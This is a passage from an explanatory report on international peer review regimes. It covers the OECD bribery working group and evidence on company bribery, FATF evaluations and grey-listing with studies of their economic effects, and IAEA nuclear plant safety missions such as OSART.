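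Britain then moved quickly. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, published its proposals in November 2008, the government followed with a draft bill in March 2009, and Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. The Act made it an offence for a company to fail to prevent bribery by people acting on its behalf, so prosecutors no longer had to show that a director was guilty. A company has a defence if it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

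The review probably brought the new law forward and drew attention to the liability of companies. The sequence of events is good evidence for this, and some delegates to the group have credited the warning about British companies with producing the law. It is much harder to argue that Britain would never have changed its law without the review. The Law Commission had first proposed reforming the bribery statutes in 1998, and a government draft had failed in 2003, so Britain had been planning a reform for a decade without completing it. The BAE affair had also caused a scandal at home, where campaigners challenged the decision in court.

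The review did not revive the Saudi investigation. American prosecutors achieved more. In 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included making false statements about its anti-bribery programme, and paid $400 million. In Britain it admitted only an accounting offence over a sale to Tanzania. Britain passed the new Act within two years of the critical report, but took much longer to enforce it. Large penalties did eventually follow, such as the £281 million that a British subsidiary of the commodities trader Glencore had to pay in 2022.

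### Asking foreign firms in Vietnam about bribes

The best evidence on whether the reviews changed companies' conduct comes from Jensen and Malesky's study of foreign firms in Vietnam. They added their list question to a large annual survey of investors. Of the 10,064 respondents, 5,689 worked for firms that had entered the country after 2005, recently enough for the respondents to remember how the firms had registered.

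Managers were asked how many of the listed steps their firm had taken to speed up its licence. Three were harmless: following the procedure on a website, hiring a local law or consulting firm, and looking for a domestic partner that had already registered. A random half of the firms also saw a fourth, paying an informal charge. Only an answer of "four" would have revealed that a particular firm had paid, and most managers answered one or two.

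Firms given the short list reported an average of 1.629 activities, and firms given the long list reported 1.882. The difference of 0.253 means that about 25 per cent of firms had paid bribes.

Relying on a direct question would have given a misleading result. When the same survey asked firms directly about unofficial payments, the share of member-state firms that refused to answer rose from 26 per cent before Phase 3 to 33 per cent after it, while refusals to answer the list question did not rise. If the firms that had paid were the most likely to refuse the direct question, bribery would have appeared to fall even if no firm had changed its conduct.

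Jensen and Malesky compared firms that registered before Phase 3 with those that registered afterwards. They used 2010 as the cutoff for all member states, because by then the OECD had published the timetable and companies knew that scrutiny was coming. The simple averages are as follows.

| Share of firms that paid a bribe at registration | Before Phase 3 | After Phase 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
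| Firms from member states | 30% | 22% | −8 points |
| Firms from other states | 21% | 27% | +6 points |

Member-state firms thus improved by about 14 points relative to the others. After adjusting for industry, size, ownership and other differences, Jensen and Malesky put the figure at 19.3 points. The 95 per cent range is roughly 5 to 34 points, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

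In the adjusted estimate, bribery by other firms rose by 14.4 points, while bribery by member-state firms fell by only about 5. Three quarters of the estimated effect is therefore an increase that member-state firms seem to have avoided, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Jensen and Malesky also tried to separate fear of prosecution from fear of a bad reputation. Among firms whose home governments had recently investigated or punished any foreign bribery, bribery fell by about 8 points, an improvement of 22.5 points relative to non-member firms. Among firms from member states that had enforced nothing, it stayed about level. They conclude that reputation kept firms from bribing more, but that only enforcement made them bribe less. This is plausible, but the gap of about 9 points between the two groups of member-state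 firms is smaller than the standard error of either estimate.

The evidence for some effect of reputation is better. Japanese and South Korean firms improved by 21 points relative to Taiwanese and Singaporean ones, although Japan and South Korea were prosecuting almost nobody. The estimated share of British firms that paid bribes fell from 45 to 24 per cent after the Bribery Act, but the survey reached too few British firms for much confidence in either number.

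Phase 3 also coincided with other changes. Britain passed its Bribery Act in 2010, and the United States had begun to impose very large fines, including on foreign companies. A Japanese manager might have feared American prosecutors more than an OECD report about Japan.

The results on larger bribes are weaker. About 19 per cent of firms that competed for government contracts had paid a "commission" to win one, but the survey covered only the previous year, so it can't show what happened before Phase 3. Firms from member states paid such commissions less often, though this difference did not hold in every version of the analysis.

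### Bribery by firms outside the agreement

The rise in bribery among non-member firms surprised Jensen and Malesky. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) offered an explanation in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*. If four firms each have a one in four chance of winning a contract worth $10 million by bribing an official, the expected value of bribing is $2.5 million for each firm, before the cost of the bribe. If two of them stop because they fear prosecution at home, the other two each have a one in two chance, and the expected value doubles. A bribe that was not worth paying before may now be worth paying. By deterring member firms, the convention can therefore increase bribery by non-member firms.

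Chapman and colleagues' model also implies that firms from member states may bribe through intermediaries, and they found signs of this in Vietnam. Firms from states that enforced the convention were more likely to subcontract to local businesses, which can pay the bribe and add it to the bill. The list question can't detect this, because it treats hiring a local law or consulting firm as harmless. Some of the fall in bribery it recorded may therefore reflect firms switching from paying bribes directly to paying them through intermediaries.

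Firms may also have stayed away from the most corrupt countries. Crippa (2023), in *Do Corporate Regulations Deter or Stimulate Investment?*, studied where 3,871 firms invested between 2006 and 2011. Firms from convention states were up to 27 per cent more likely than others to invest in moderately corrupt countries, such as Mexico or Italy, and 52 per cent less likely to invest in extremely corrupt ones, such as Nigeria or Kazakhstan. He argues that a home-country ban helps a firm refuse a bribe where it can still win business honestly. An official who knows that American companies can't pay may not bother to ask. Where bribes decide who gets the contract, a firm that refuses to pay loses it and invests elsewhere.

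Crippa puts Vietnam in the extremely corrupt group, which complicates Jensen and Malesky's earlier result. They compared firms that arrived before 2010 with firms that arrived later, rather than following the same firms over time. If member-state firms that would have bribed stopped coming, average bribery among member-state firms would fall even if no firm changed its behavior. Chapman and colleagues found that the share of new firms and capital from enforcing states fell after Phase 3. Fewer bribes by member-state firms would still be a success for the convention, but Vietnamese officials might receive as many bribes as before.

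Vietnam could also be unusual, since firms from member and non-member states compete so closely there. In *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026) therefore studied 195 countries and territories from 2000 to 2019. Counting all prosecutions would make a country that pursues its own companies energetically look more corrupt than one that ignores them, so they counted only cases that first came to light outside the company's home country, which left 658 of 1,445 cases.

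They found that bribery fell among firms whose home states had entered Phase 3. Where those firms faced little competition from firms outside the stricter regime, the fall was about equal to the previous total number of cases. Bribery by the outside firms rose as competition increased. At the highest levels of competition, that rise was nearly twice the reduction among firms from Phase 3 states.

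These estimates rest on few cases. The 658 cases are spread over 195 places and 20 years, or about one per place every six years, and they include allegations that courts have not yet decided. It is hard to believe that bribery by member-state firms virtually disappeared. The pattern is more convincing than the numbers, because it appears where the theory predicts and matches what happened in Vietnam. It suggests that the convention reduces bribery most where members' companies compete mainly with one another, and may do little to reduce total bribery where they compete with companies from China, which has not joined.

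### How officials describe the pressure

In 2015, 192 delegates and OECD staff members received a questionnaire about the group, and 74 answered. Just over three quarters of them thought that the group put peer pressure on states to a large extent or completely, and about half thought the same of public pressure. Among the delegates, 90 per cent agreed that they felt under pressure to carry out recommendations. People who thought the process a waste of time may have been less likely to reply, and delegates can feel pressure without their states changing policy. Interviews with 17 delegates and staff members between 2014 and 2020 help to explain what the pressure leads to.

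Delegates described tense meetings and sharp questioning by people they would meet again three months later. Many are prosecutors or justice ministry officials who need help from the same colleagues in cross-border investigations, and a reputation for being uncooperative makes that help harder to get. Delegates especially dreaded a repeat evaluation, which takes officials in several ministries away from their normal work. In some countries, the threat of one led to at least a minimal reform.

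But this pressure acts on the official who attends the meetings. A justice ministry official may come home determined to act but find that the finance ministry, which has never had to face the group, isn't interested. One delegate told the government about a negative report and got little reaction. Few voters worry about bribes that companies pay in distant countries, so ministers can usually ignore the subject without much risk.

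Scandals can make governments much more active against foreign bribery, as the revelations about the engineering company Siemens did in Germany and the BAE affair did in Britain. The group's earlier reports are useful at such moments because they already list the gaps in the law, so officials who want reform can take a ready-made proposal to a minister who needs one. This explanation fits the British case better than the idea that reviewers forced the government to act.

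Delegates also valued the group for learning, and nearly 70 per cent of respondents said it promoted learning to a large extent or completely. New members can hear how experienced prosecutors build a case, and investigators get to know the people abroad they will later ask for evidence. But in interviews, delegates talked about small budgets, overworked prosecutors and a lack of political interest, which training alone can't fix. None of them said that their obligations were unclear.

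### Who enforces the ban

Enforcement grew when Phase 3 began. Crippa and colleagues count 259 cases that convention states brought in the five years before 2010 and 641 in the following five. But most of the growth came from a few countries, and American prosecutors were becoming more active before the reviews changed.

By the end of 2024, members had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies in criminal proceedings for foreign bribery, and had imposed another 201 administrative or civil sanctions. But the OECD also reports that 16 of the 46 parties had never sanctioned anyone. New criminal sanctions against individuals fell from about 30 a year between 1999 and 2021 to about 22 a year between 2022 and 2024. More of the recent growth has come from settlements with companies.

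Transparency International rates each country's enforcement, taking account of its share of world exports. The number of countries in the top category has fallen since 2018.

| Year of the rating | Countries rated as active enforcers |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Germany, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| 2018 | Germany, Israel, Italy, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
| 2020 | Israel, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |
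| 2022 | Switzerland, United States |

A country can drop out of the top group because a few large cases have ended, so a single change of group may mean little. Still, after more than twenty years of reviews, very few governments regularly enforce their foreign bribery laws, even though critics of other anti-corruption procedures hold these reviews up as a model. The reviews have been much better at getting members to pass laws than at getting them to prosecute.

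### What the American pause did to the group's leverage

On 10 February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the FCPA and barred new investigations unless the Attorney General approved them individually. According to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*, the administration argued that "overexpansive and unpredictable" enforcement was harming American competitiveness and national security. The competitiveness argument is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the convention, which forbids prosecutors to consider national economic interest.

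The order mattered to the Working Group because American prosecutors had been charging foreign companies, which the reviewers could not do. US law reaches many such companies if they have business or financial links to the United States, so a company could face charges there even if its own government did nothing. In the data of Crippa and colleagues, 351 cases first came to light in a country that was neither the company's home nor the place of the alleged bribe. That country was the United States in 231 cases, about two thirds of them.

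Some enforcement continued. In June 2025 the Justice Department issued new guidelines that allowed cases to resume but gave priority to bribery connected with drug cartels, national security or losses to American companies. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former manager pleaded guilty under the FCPA that month, though the manager's former company had settled its own case in 2012. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) describes the department's first case, brought in November, under a newer law against foreign officials who demand bribes. The convention covers only the people and companies that pay bribes, so this case falls outside it. Nephew (2026) argues in *A Year Later* that the pause and staff cuts have weakened American enforcement and American leadership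 on corruption.

The group's procedure has continued much as before. The American delegation attended the March 2025 meeting and explained the order, whereas the United States has refused to appear at the UPR. The group also pressed Denmark at that meeting about its late reports. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand formally asked to join the convention in 2025, and Ukraine became a member of the group that December.

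Other prosecutors have also tried to fill the gap. Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint taskforce within weeks of the order, and Bracewell (2025) notes that they invited like-minded agencies elsewhere to join. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Other Countries Can Fill U.S. Void in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) says that agencies from 62 countries had helped with successful American cases over the previous decade, and that doing more themselves would be a small step. That seems optimistic, because sending documents to Washington takes much less money and political courage than prosecuting a large employer at home, and 16 parties have not imposed a single sanction.

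The pause therefore left the group's formal powers intact but probably weakened its influence over reluctant governments. A delegate from a country with no convictions can now answer criticism by pointing to the United States, and companies from that country have less reason to expect American prosecutors to step in. Governments that enforce the ban have more reason to worry that their exporters will lose business. The effect on companies' conduct will take years to measure, since foreign bribery investigations are slow and many current cases began long before the order.

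The group could order a repeat evaluation of the United States, or warn others about American companies as it once did about British ones. That warning worked partly because the British government accepted that weak enforcement hurt its companies' reputation. The Trump administration has argued that enforcement was hurting American companies, so a similar warning would probably have much less effect in Washington.

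## FATF mutual evaluations and the grey list

Unlike the OECD's bribery group, which has no strong penalty of its own, FATF has the grey list. Governments have rewritten laws to stay off it because they expect foreign banks and investors to avoid listed countries. Researchers disagree about whether banks and investors do avoid them.

### From persuasion to public lists

The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989 as a temporary task force against drug money. It issued its 40 Recommendations a year later, and its members began to review one another. They relied on persuasion at first and explicitly rejected a blacklist, though they could threaten expulsion. *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (Nershi 2021) recounts that FATF threatened to expel Austria unless it dropped a financial secrecy law, and Austria complied.

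FATF could not threaten non-members with expulsion, and small countries with large financial sectors had good reason to keep selling secrecy. In February 2000 FATF therefore announced that it would list "non-cooperative" jurisdictions and set out penalties its members might impose, from warnings to banks up to full economic sanctions. It reviewed 29 jurisdictions and listed 15 of them that June. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama quickly met all its demands. Only Nauru moved too slowly to satisfy FATF, and the United States eventually imposed restrictions on it.

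The present lists date from 2010. FATF does not ask governments to penalize countries on the grey list. The black list is for countries that FATF considers a high risk to the financial system. FATF asks all governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar, which has been on the black list since October 2022, according to ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026).

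FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 countries and territories on the grey list in June 2026. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that FATF removed four of them on 30 October: Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco.

FATF has about 40 members, but nine regional bodies apply its standards to nearly every other country. FATF can therefore put a country on the grey list for breaking rules that its government had no vote on.

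### How an evaluation works

Assessors give each country two sets of grades. For technical compliance, they grade its laws and institutions against each of the 40 Recommendations, from "compliant" down to "non-compliant". For effectiveness, they judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as prosecuting money launderers and confiscating criminals' money, and grade each one high, substantial, moderate or low. A country with an excellent money laundering statute and no convictions can do well on the first set and badly on the second. Of the four regimes, FATF's separates compliance on paper from compliance in practice most clearly.

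Under the procedure in FATF (2024), the country submits an account of its laws and the risks it faces at least seven months before the assessors' visit. FATF also asks other governments how well the country has responded when they needed help, for instance in tracing a suspect's money. Their answers give the assessors some evidence that the country did not supply itself.

The team usually has five or six experts from other countries, including at least one lawyer, one financial specialist and one law enforcement official. All must complete a training course and disclose any conflicts of interest. They decide beforehand which subjects need the closest attention, then travel to the country to question officials, banks and other businesses.

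Three reviewers, from different countries than the assessors, check the draft for mistakes and for consistency with earlier reports. They can't change it, but the assessors have to answer their substantive comments, which the country under review also sees. The assessors and the country then meet to resolve what disagreements they can before the report goes to the plenary, the meeting of all FATF members.

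The plenary discussion lasts three to four hours, about as long as a UPR hearing. But the delegates have had the draft for six weeks, and they concentrate on a short list of disputed points, usually five and never more than seven. They can change the text only by consensus, so a country that wants a better grade has to persuade everyone in the room, and no single government can raise or lower a grade alone.

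The report ends with a short list of priorities. Normally the assessors set no more than two or three key actions for each outcome with a weak grade, and FATF's president sends the list to the responsible minister. A minister can track this list more easily than the roughly 280 recommendations a state now receives in the UPR.

Reviewing takes a lot of skilled labour, and FATF requires its members to supply it. Any member that has provided fewer experts than its share by June 2031, when the current round ends, will be charged for the shortfall.

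FATF dates the start of its fifth round of evaluations to 2024. According to FATF (2022), the order of evaluations depends on the time since a country's last one, the risk it faces, and the size of its economy and financial sector. The round should take six years, whereas countries used to wait about ten years between evaluations. A country now has three years after its report to carry out the key actions. If it fails, it automatically faces further measures, which may include public criticism.

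### Onto the grey list and off again

What happens after the report depends on the grades.

| Route | Which countries | Next report | Who judges progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular follow-up | All countries, unless their grades require more | After three years | The country reports on itself |
| Enhanced follow-up | Those that need major improvements | After three years | Experts from other members |
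| Review by the International Co-operation Review Group | Those that need fundamental improvements | After one year, then as needed | A group of experts from FATF and the regional bodies |

Countries reach the grey list through a review that poor mutual evaluation results can trigger. In the previous round, which produced most of today's list, FATF used numerical thresholds. A country qualified for review if it received one of the two lowest technical grades on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations, or on at least three of six especially important ones, which include the criminal laws on money laundering and terrorist financing. It also qualified if it was rated low on at least six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate on at least nine, with at least two rated low.

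A country that meets a threshold has a year to make progress before it can be listed. If serious gaps remain, FATF agrees an action plan with the government, which must commit to it at a high political level, and adds the country to the grey list. When FATF thinks the government has substantially completed the plan, it sends a team to check that the reforms are working and likely to last. The plenary then decides whether to remove the country from the list.

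Monaco isn't a FATF member, so Moneyval, the Council of Europe's anti-money laundering body, conducted its mutual evaluation and adopted the report in December 2022. The evaluators wanted closer supervision of businesses and more investigations, prosecutions and confiscations. Over the next year, Monaco changed its laws and created a new authority to collect financial intelligence and supervise firms.

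FATF recognised this progress but still put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024. Monaco's action plan was mostly about how it applied its rules. It had to send more requests abroad to find and seize criminal assets, penalise firms that broke the rules, and give its investigating judges and prosecutors more resources. In 2025 the European Union added Monaco to its list of high-risk countries, which obliges European banks to apply extra checks.

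*Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list* (Tanti, 2026) describes FATF's June 2026 decision on Monaco's reforms as a preliminary pass. An on-site assessment still had to follow. Monaco was still waiting for a final decision in mid-October (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). FATF removed it from the list at the end of that month, 28 months after adding it and almost four years after the evaluation.

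The order of events suggests that the evaluation was enough to make Monaco pass new laws, while FATF used the listing to press for their enforcement. But Monaco is rich and earns part of its income by managing foreigners' money, so it had the means and an unusually strong motive to get off the list. Other countries have moved more slowly. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that when Monaco came off in October 2026, FATF warned Vietnam about its slow progress.

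### Listed countries changed their laws faster

The best evidence that listing changes laws comes from laws against terrorist financing. Fewer than ten countries had made it a crime in 2001. About 20 had strong laws against it in 2009, a year before the first of the current lists, and more than 100 had them roughly six years later.

Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared how long listed and unlisted countries took to adopt such laws. Her 2019 article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, concludes that listing significantly increased the number of countries that had them. In a later talk about her book, Morse said that an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of having a strong law after 60 months, compared with almost 100 per cent for a listed country.

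She also said that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. This fits the figures of 100 and 25 per cent, a fourfold difference, if "eight times" refers to the rate of adoption. If a quarter of the unlisted countries adopt a law within 60 months, three quarters do not. At eight times that rate, the share without a law would be 0.75 to the power of eight, or 10 per cent, so 90 per cent would have one.

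FATF lists countries because their controls are weak, so listed and unlisted countries differed from the start. In 2009 about 20 per cent of the countries that FATF never listed already had strong laws, but none of those it later listed did. The listed countries still overtook countries with far more money and legal expertise. Their weaker start makes this more impressive in one way, because one would expect the countries with the weakest controls to reform last. Morse says Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, were slower than many listed countries.

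The comparison gives weaker evidence about which part of the process made the difference. A listed country gets a detailed action plan, regular meetings with reviewers, and often technical help. If the plan includes a terrorist financing law, the country can't leave the list until it passes one. Listed countries might have reformed nearly as fast if they had received the same plan and meetings without being publicly listed.

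Morse's account of who pressed for reform suggests that publicity mattered. She found that countries where cross-border banking was most important complied fastest, and that banks in listed countries often lobbied their governments for stricter rules, which banks seldom do. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad also lobbied. Turkey's case is less clear, because FATF also threatened its membership.

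### Do banks and investors react?

Banks may lobby because they have lost business or because they expect to lose it. Several teams have studied payments, bank lending and investment to try to find out which.

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. Kida and Paetzold wrote *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Lagarda and Verastegui wrote *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026) for the Inter-American Development Bank. Case-Ruchala and Nance published their statistical test of the market account in 2024.

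| Study | Data | Method | Result after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly payments between countries, 2004–2014 | Compares payments with the dates of listing | 7–10% fewer payments received; no consistent change in payments sent |
| Kida and Paetzold | Quarterly capital flows of 89 mostly emerging and developing economies, 2000–2017 | Lasso, a machine learning technique that selects which other factors to control for | Inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |
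| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid, 2000–2020 | Compares countries listed from 2010 onwards with countries never listed | No statistically significant effect on any measure |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking transactions, capital flows and currency trading | Machine learning, plus a test for a sudden change when FATF publishes the list | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

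The IMF estimate by Kida and Paetzold is 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or about 1.9 per cent of annual GDP. For a country that produces $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter, that means foreign inflows fall by about $760 million in a quarter. The estimate by Lagarda and Verastegui implies a fall of $130 million to $260 million for the same country, so the IMF estimate is about three to six times as large.

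Kida and Paetzold also estimated the fall in each type of inflow separately, so the parts don't add up to the total. Direct investment, such as building or buying a factory, fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP. Portfolio investment in shares and bonds fell by 2.9 per cent, and other flows, including bank loans and trade credit, by 3.6 per cent. In a simpler analysis of the quarters around listing, inflows dropped sharply and then recovered.

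Case-Ruchala and Nance first repeated Morse's test of whether markets penalise listed countries. In her 2019 article, Morse had found that cross-border bank lending to listed countries was about 15 per cent lower. But so many countries lacked data on inflation, debt and other control variables that only ten of the 47 listed countries remained in the sample. When Case-Ruchala and Nance dropped the controls and included all 47, the estimated fall shrank to about 3 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

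Case-Ruchala and Nance then used a newer method and a longer period. Older methods can give wrong results when countries join a list at different times, because they partly compare newly listed countries with countries already on the list. The newer method groups countries by listing date, compares each group with countries that FATF never listed, and averages the results. Case-Ruchala and Nance found no significant effect of listing across six measures of money entering or leaving a country.

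The finding of "no significant effect" is weaker than it sounds because the estimates are imprecise. The central estimate for quarterly bank lending was a fall of about 9 per cent, but the 95 per cent range ran from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 26 per cent, which easily includes Morse's figure. With annual data, the central estimate was a rise of about 14 per cent. The newer method therefore provides little evidence for or against a large loss. The simpler test on all 47 countries is more precise and suggests that 15 per cent is too high as an average, but it has the methodological weakness that Case-Ruchala and Nance set out to fix.

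They also studied how banks decide, using seven interviews with industry experts and earlier research on compliance departments. Banks check customers against dozens or even hundreds of lists, and many pay specialist companies for information on individual clients. A list of countries is crude by comparison. A group of 13 global banks publishes a 107-question questionnaire for assessing client banks, and none of the questions is about FATF's lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance conclude that the financial threat is largely a myth, though governments act on it.

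Lagarda and Verastegui suggest that grey-listing a country triggers automatic checks at the large international banks that process other banks' payments, which makes it slower and more expensive to send money there. Their main evidence is the timing, since inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 per cent of GDP when FATF published its decision. After removal from the list, countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, perhaps because reopening a closed relationship costs a bank money. But they infer the banks' role from the flows and did not observe the banks' decisions.

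Part of the disagreement may arise because some money leaves before a country is listed. A bank that reads a poor evaluation may cut its exposure a year before the listing, and comparing the months just before and after the listing would miss that loss. Lagarda and Verastegui found signs of this, and Kida and Paetzold saw money leaving some countries a few quarters early. An estimate of the whole process's cost should include these earlier losses, but an estimate of the listing's own effect should leave them out.

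The period matters too, because the IMF sample starts in 2000, when powerful governments backed FATF's first blacklist with threats of sanctions. Nershi studied that list by comparing each country with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of similar countries not on the list. In a third of her sample, GDP per head was lower than the twin's over the following decade. Poorer countries suffered almost no harm, while richer ones with large service sectors suffered more. She attributes the list's power mainly to government coercion, and losses that governments cause by restricting business aren't evidence that markets punish listed countries on their own.

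The grey list itself imposes no restrictions, but governments still influence how banks react to it. The US Treasury's financial crime office tells American banks to consider FATF's position when they review their procedures, according to Newsroom America, and banks that neglect their checks risk large fines. The apparent market reaction to a listing may therefore come partly from banks' fear of their own regulators.

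Listing probably reduces the money coming into some countries, especially open emerging economies that depend on foreign banks. Lagarda and Verastegui found the effect in these economies, and the drop in payments recorded by Collin and colleagues is consistent with it. The IMF figure is harder to accept as a typical loss because the later estimate is much smaller. But the dispute over money doesn't undermine the finding on laws, because governments act on the loss they expect.

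### Better grades and less crime

Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so researchers cannot directly measure whether FATF has reduced it. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results concern pressure on governments, not the amount of crime.

Terrorism is easier to study because researchers can count attacks. Morse reports that countries that adopted comprehensive terrorist financing laws went on to have fewer and less deadly attacks. She warns that this is only a correlation. A country worried enough to pass such a law has probably also given more money to its police and intelligence services.

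Researchers can use FATF's grades to compare countries' controls. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), for example, draw on the 40 Recommendations and treat the 11 outcomes as a measure of enforcement. Such work is only as reliable as the grades, which come from a short visit and figures that the country largely supplies. Assessors can count prosecutions much more easily than cases the police missed.

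Governments had begun to apply anti-money laundering rules to cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers can swap digital coins for ordinary money. Nershi tested enforcement of these rules with trade records collected directly from exchanges, rather than relying on anyone's report. Such rules often require more checks above a certain amount. If the threshold were $1,000, a customer with something to hide might make several trades of $990, so Nershi looked for unusual clusters of trades just below thresholds.

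She found that countries differed in how strictly they enforced the rules, and concluded that existing evaluations do not measure this adequately. The method covers only one small part of finance, and some people may split up their trades simply for privacy. But it shows that outsiders can sometimes check enforcement from transaction records, without waiting for a government to describe its own performance.

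Other evidence also suggests a wide gap between law and practice. According to Nershi, 96 per cent of countries comply or largely comply with the Recommendation to criminalise money laundering. But she also cites field experiments that tested whether firms checked their customers as international standards require. The compliance rate was 30 per cent in the United States and 52 per cent in the United Kingdom, both founding members of FATF that have never been on the grey list.

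### Laws for show

These figures support one of the oldest complaints about FATF, that governments pass laws to satisfy the assessors and then do little with them. A listed government under financial pressure has a strong incentive to pass statutes, because FATF can check those most quickly. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while the economic costs are real.

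FATF has done more than most review bodies to check whether countries' laws work in practice. It added effectiveness grades in 2013, and it now sends a team to check that reforms work before it removes a country from the grey list. Monaco was listed even though it had passed new laws.

Governments can also fake effectiveness. If FATF asks for more prosecutions, the police can bring small, easy cases and leave politically connected launderers alone. Morse notes that even specialists disagree about what effective enforcement looks like. FATF has begun to pay more attention to how much criminal money a country freezes and recovers. These amounts are harder to fake than a new law, but they also depend on how much criminal money there is to find.

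### Who bears the cost

FATF asks much the same of a small island state as of a large economy. Morse gives the example of a country like Fiji, which might reasonably say that it has little financial crime and more urgent uses for its few trained officials. It would still need the required laws and people to administer them. A rich country with weak enforcement may handle far more dirty money and stay off the grey list because its laws meet the standards.

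Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counted only three places on the grey list in the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Bulgaria and Monaco have since come off it. Of the 22 places on the list in June 2026, seven were UN-classified least developed countries.

Poorer countries often do have weaker laws and fewer investigators, so the pattern does not prove bias. But the penalty can fall on people who had no part in the failure. When international banks withdraw from a country, migrants pay more to send money home and small firms struggle to pay foreign suppliers. Morse says that some Caribbean countries where four or five international banks used to do business now have one. For a time, no international bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Morse attributes the withdrawals partly to FATF's lists and partly to stricter capital rules for banks and other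 costs.

FATF can't easily control this. It has told banks to judge each customer's risk rather than abandon whole countries, but a bank that earns little in a small market may find it cheaper to leave. If Lagarda and Verastegui's recovery estimates are right, some of the damage remains even after the government has done everything FATF asked.

In October 2024 FATF changed its rules to give priority in reviews for possible listing to its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. It normally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. Those it does review get two years to improve before a decision, instead of one. These changes should move the list toward countries that matter more to world finance, but the effect will take time to appear because many countries now on the list were listed after evaluations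 under the old rules.

### Pressure on charities

Recommendation 8 is meant to stop terrorists from abusing charities, but some governments have used it to justify controlling their critics. In December 2020, a year after a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey passed a law letting the interior ministry inspect associations every year and suspend officials charged with terrorism offences. Human rights groups objected that Turkish prosecutors often bring such charges against peaceful activists. When FATF put Turkey on the grey list in October 2021, it also urged the government not to disrupt the work of legitimate charities.

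FATF had never asked for a law like Turkey's, but the evaluation gave the government a respectable reason to pass one. In 2023 FATF revised Recommendation 8 so that governments have to identify which charities are at risk and keep any restrictions proportionate. According to ANI, FATF similarly asks governments to apply extra checks in Myanmar without disrupting humanitarian aid.

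## IAEA peer missions on nuclear safety and security

The IAEA sends peer reviewers only when a government invites them and, unlike FATF, can't penalise a government that ignores them. The host government agrees the scope of each mission with the agency and decides afterwards what to do with the advice. Any effect these missions have must therefore come mainly from learning and peer pressure.

A state can invite three main kinds of mission.

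| Mission | What the team reviews | Running since | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) | How a nuclear power plant is run | 1982 | The report, after 90 days, unless the host country objects |
| Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) | The national regulator and the laws it works under | 2006 | The report, if the government agrees |
| International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) | Protection against theft and sabotage | 1995 | Very little, unless the host publishes the report |

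### One review of a power plant

The Mühleberg plant in Switzerland hosted an OSART mission in 2012. Before such a mission, managers compare the plant's practices with the IAEA's safety standards and can fix some problems before the team arrives. They also send the team background documents. The IAEA and the host agree at a preparatory meeting which areas the team will cover.

The team consists of specialists from other countries and IAEA staff. According to guidance from the IAEA (2023), the team spends a substantial part of the mission watching how people at the plant work. A reviewer might read the procedure for repairing a pump, ask a maintenance crew how they use it, and then watch them do the job. The team discusses its tentative conclusions with the plant's specialists as the review proceeds. The mission does not cover security, but a reviewer who notices a security problem can tell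 the plant manager.

The team makes recommendations where the plant falls short of an IAEA standard and suggestions where it could do better. It also records good practices that other plants might copy. It does not give the plant an overall grade, and the IAEA says an OSART mission does not try to evaluate a plant's safety performance as a whole.

The plant and the national regulator can comment on the report before the IAEA finalises it. For the first 90 days, only they and the IAEA may see it. Many hosts then put it on their websites, according to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* The agency also keeps a database of findings from the published reports. But nobody has systematically collected the lessons from reviews of new plants before they start up, according to the World Association of Nuclear Operators' *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025).

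About 18 months after the mission, three to five reviewers return to check each finding. The team returned to Mühleberg in June 2014, after 20 months. NS Energy reports that the operator had resolved every finding or made satisfactory progress on it. Among other changes, it had strengthened its monitoring of the plant and further reduced workers' radiation doses. At Ostrovets in Belarus, a six-member team spent five days on a follow-up in 2021. World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets* reports that the operator had fully resolved several findings from 2019 but still had work to finish on others.

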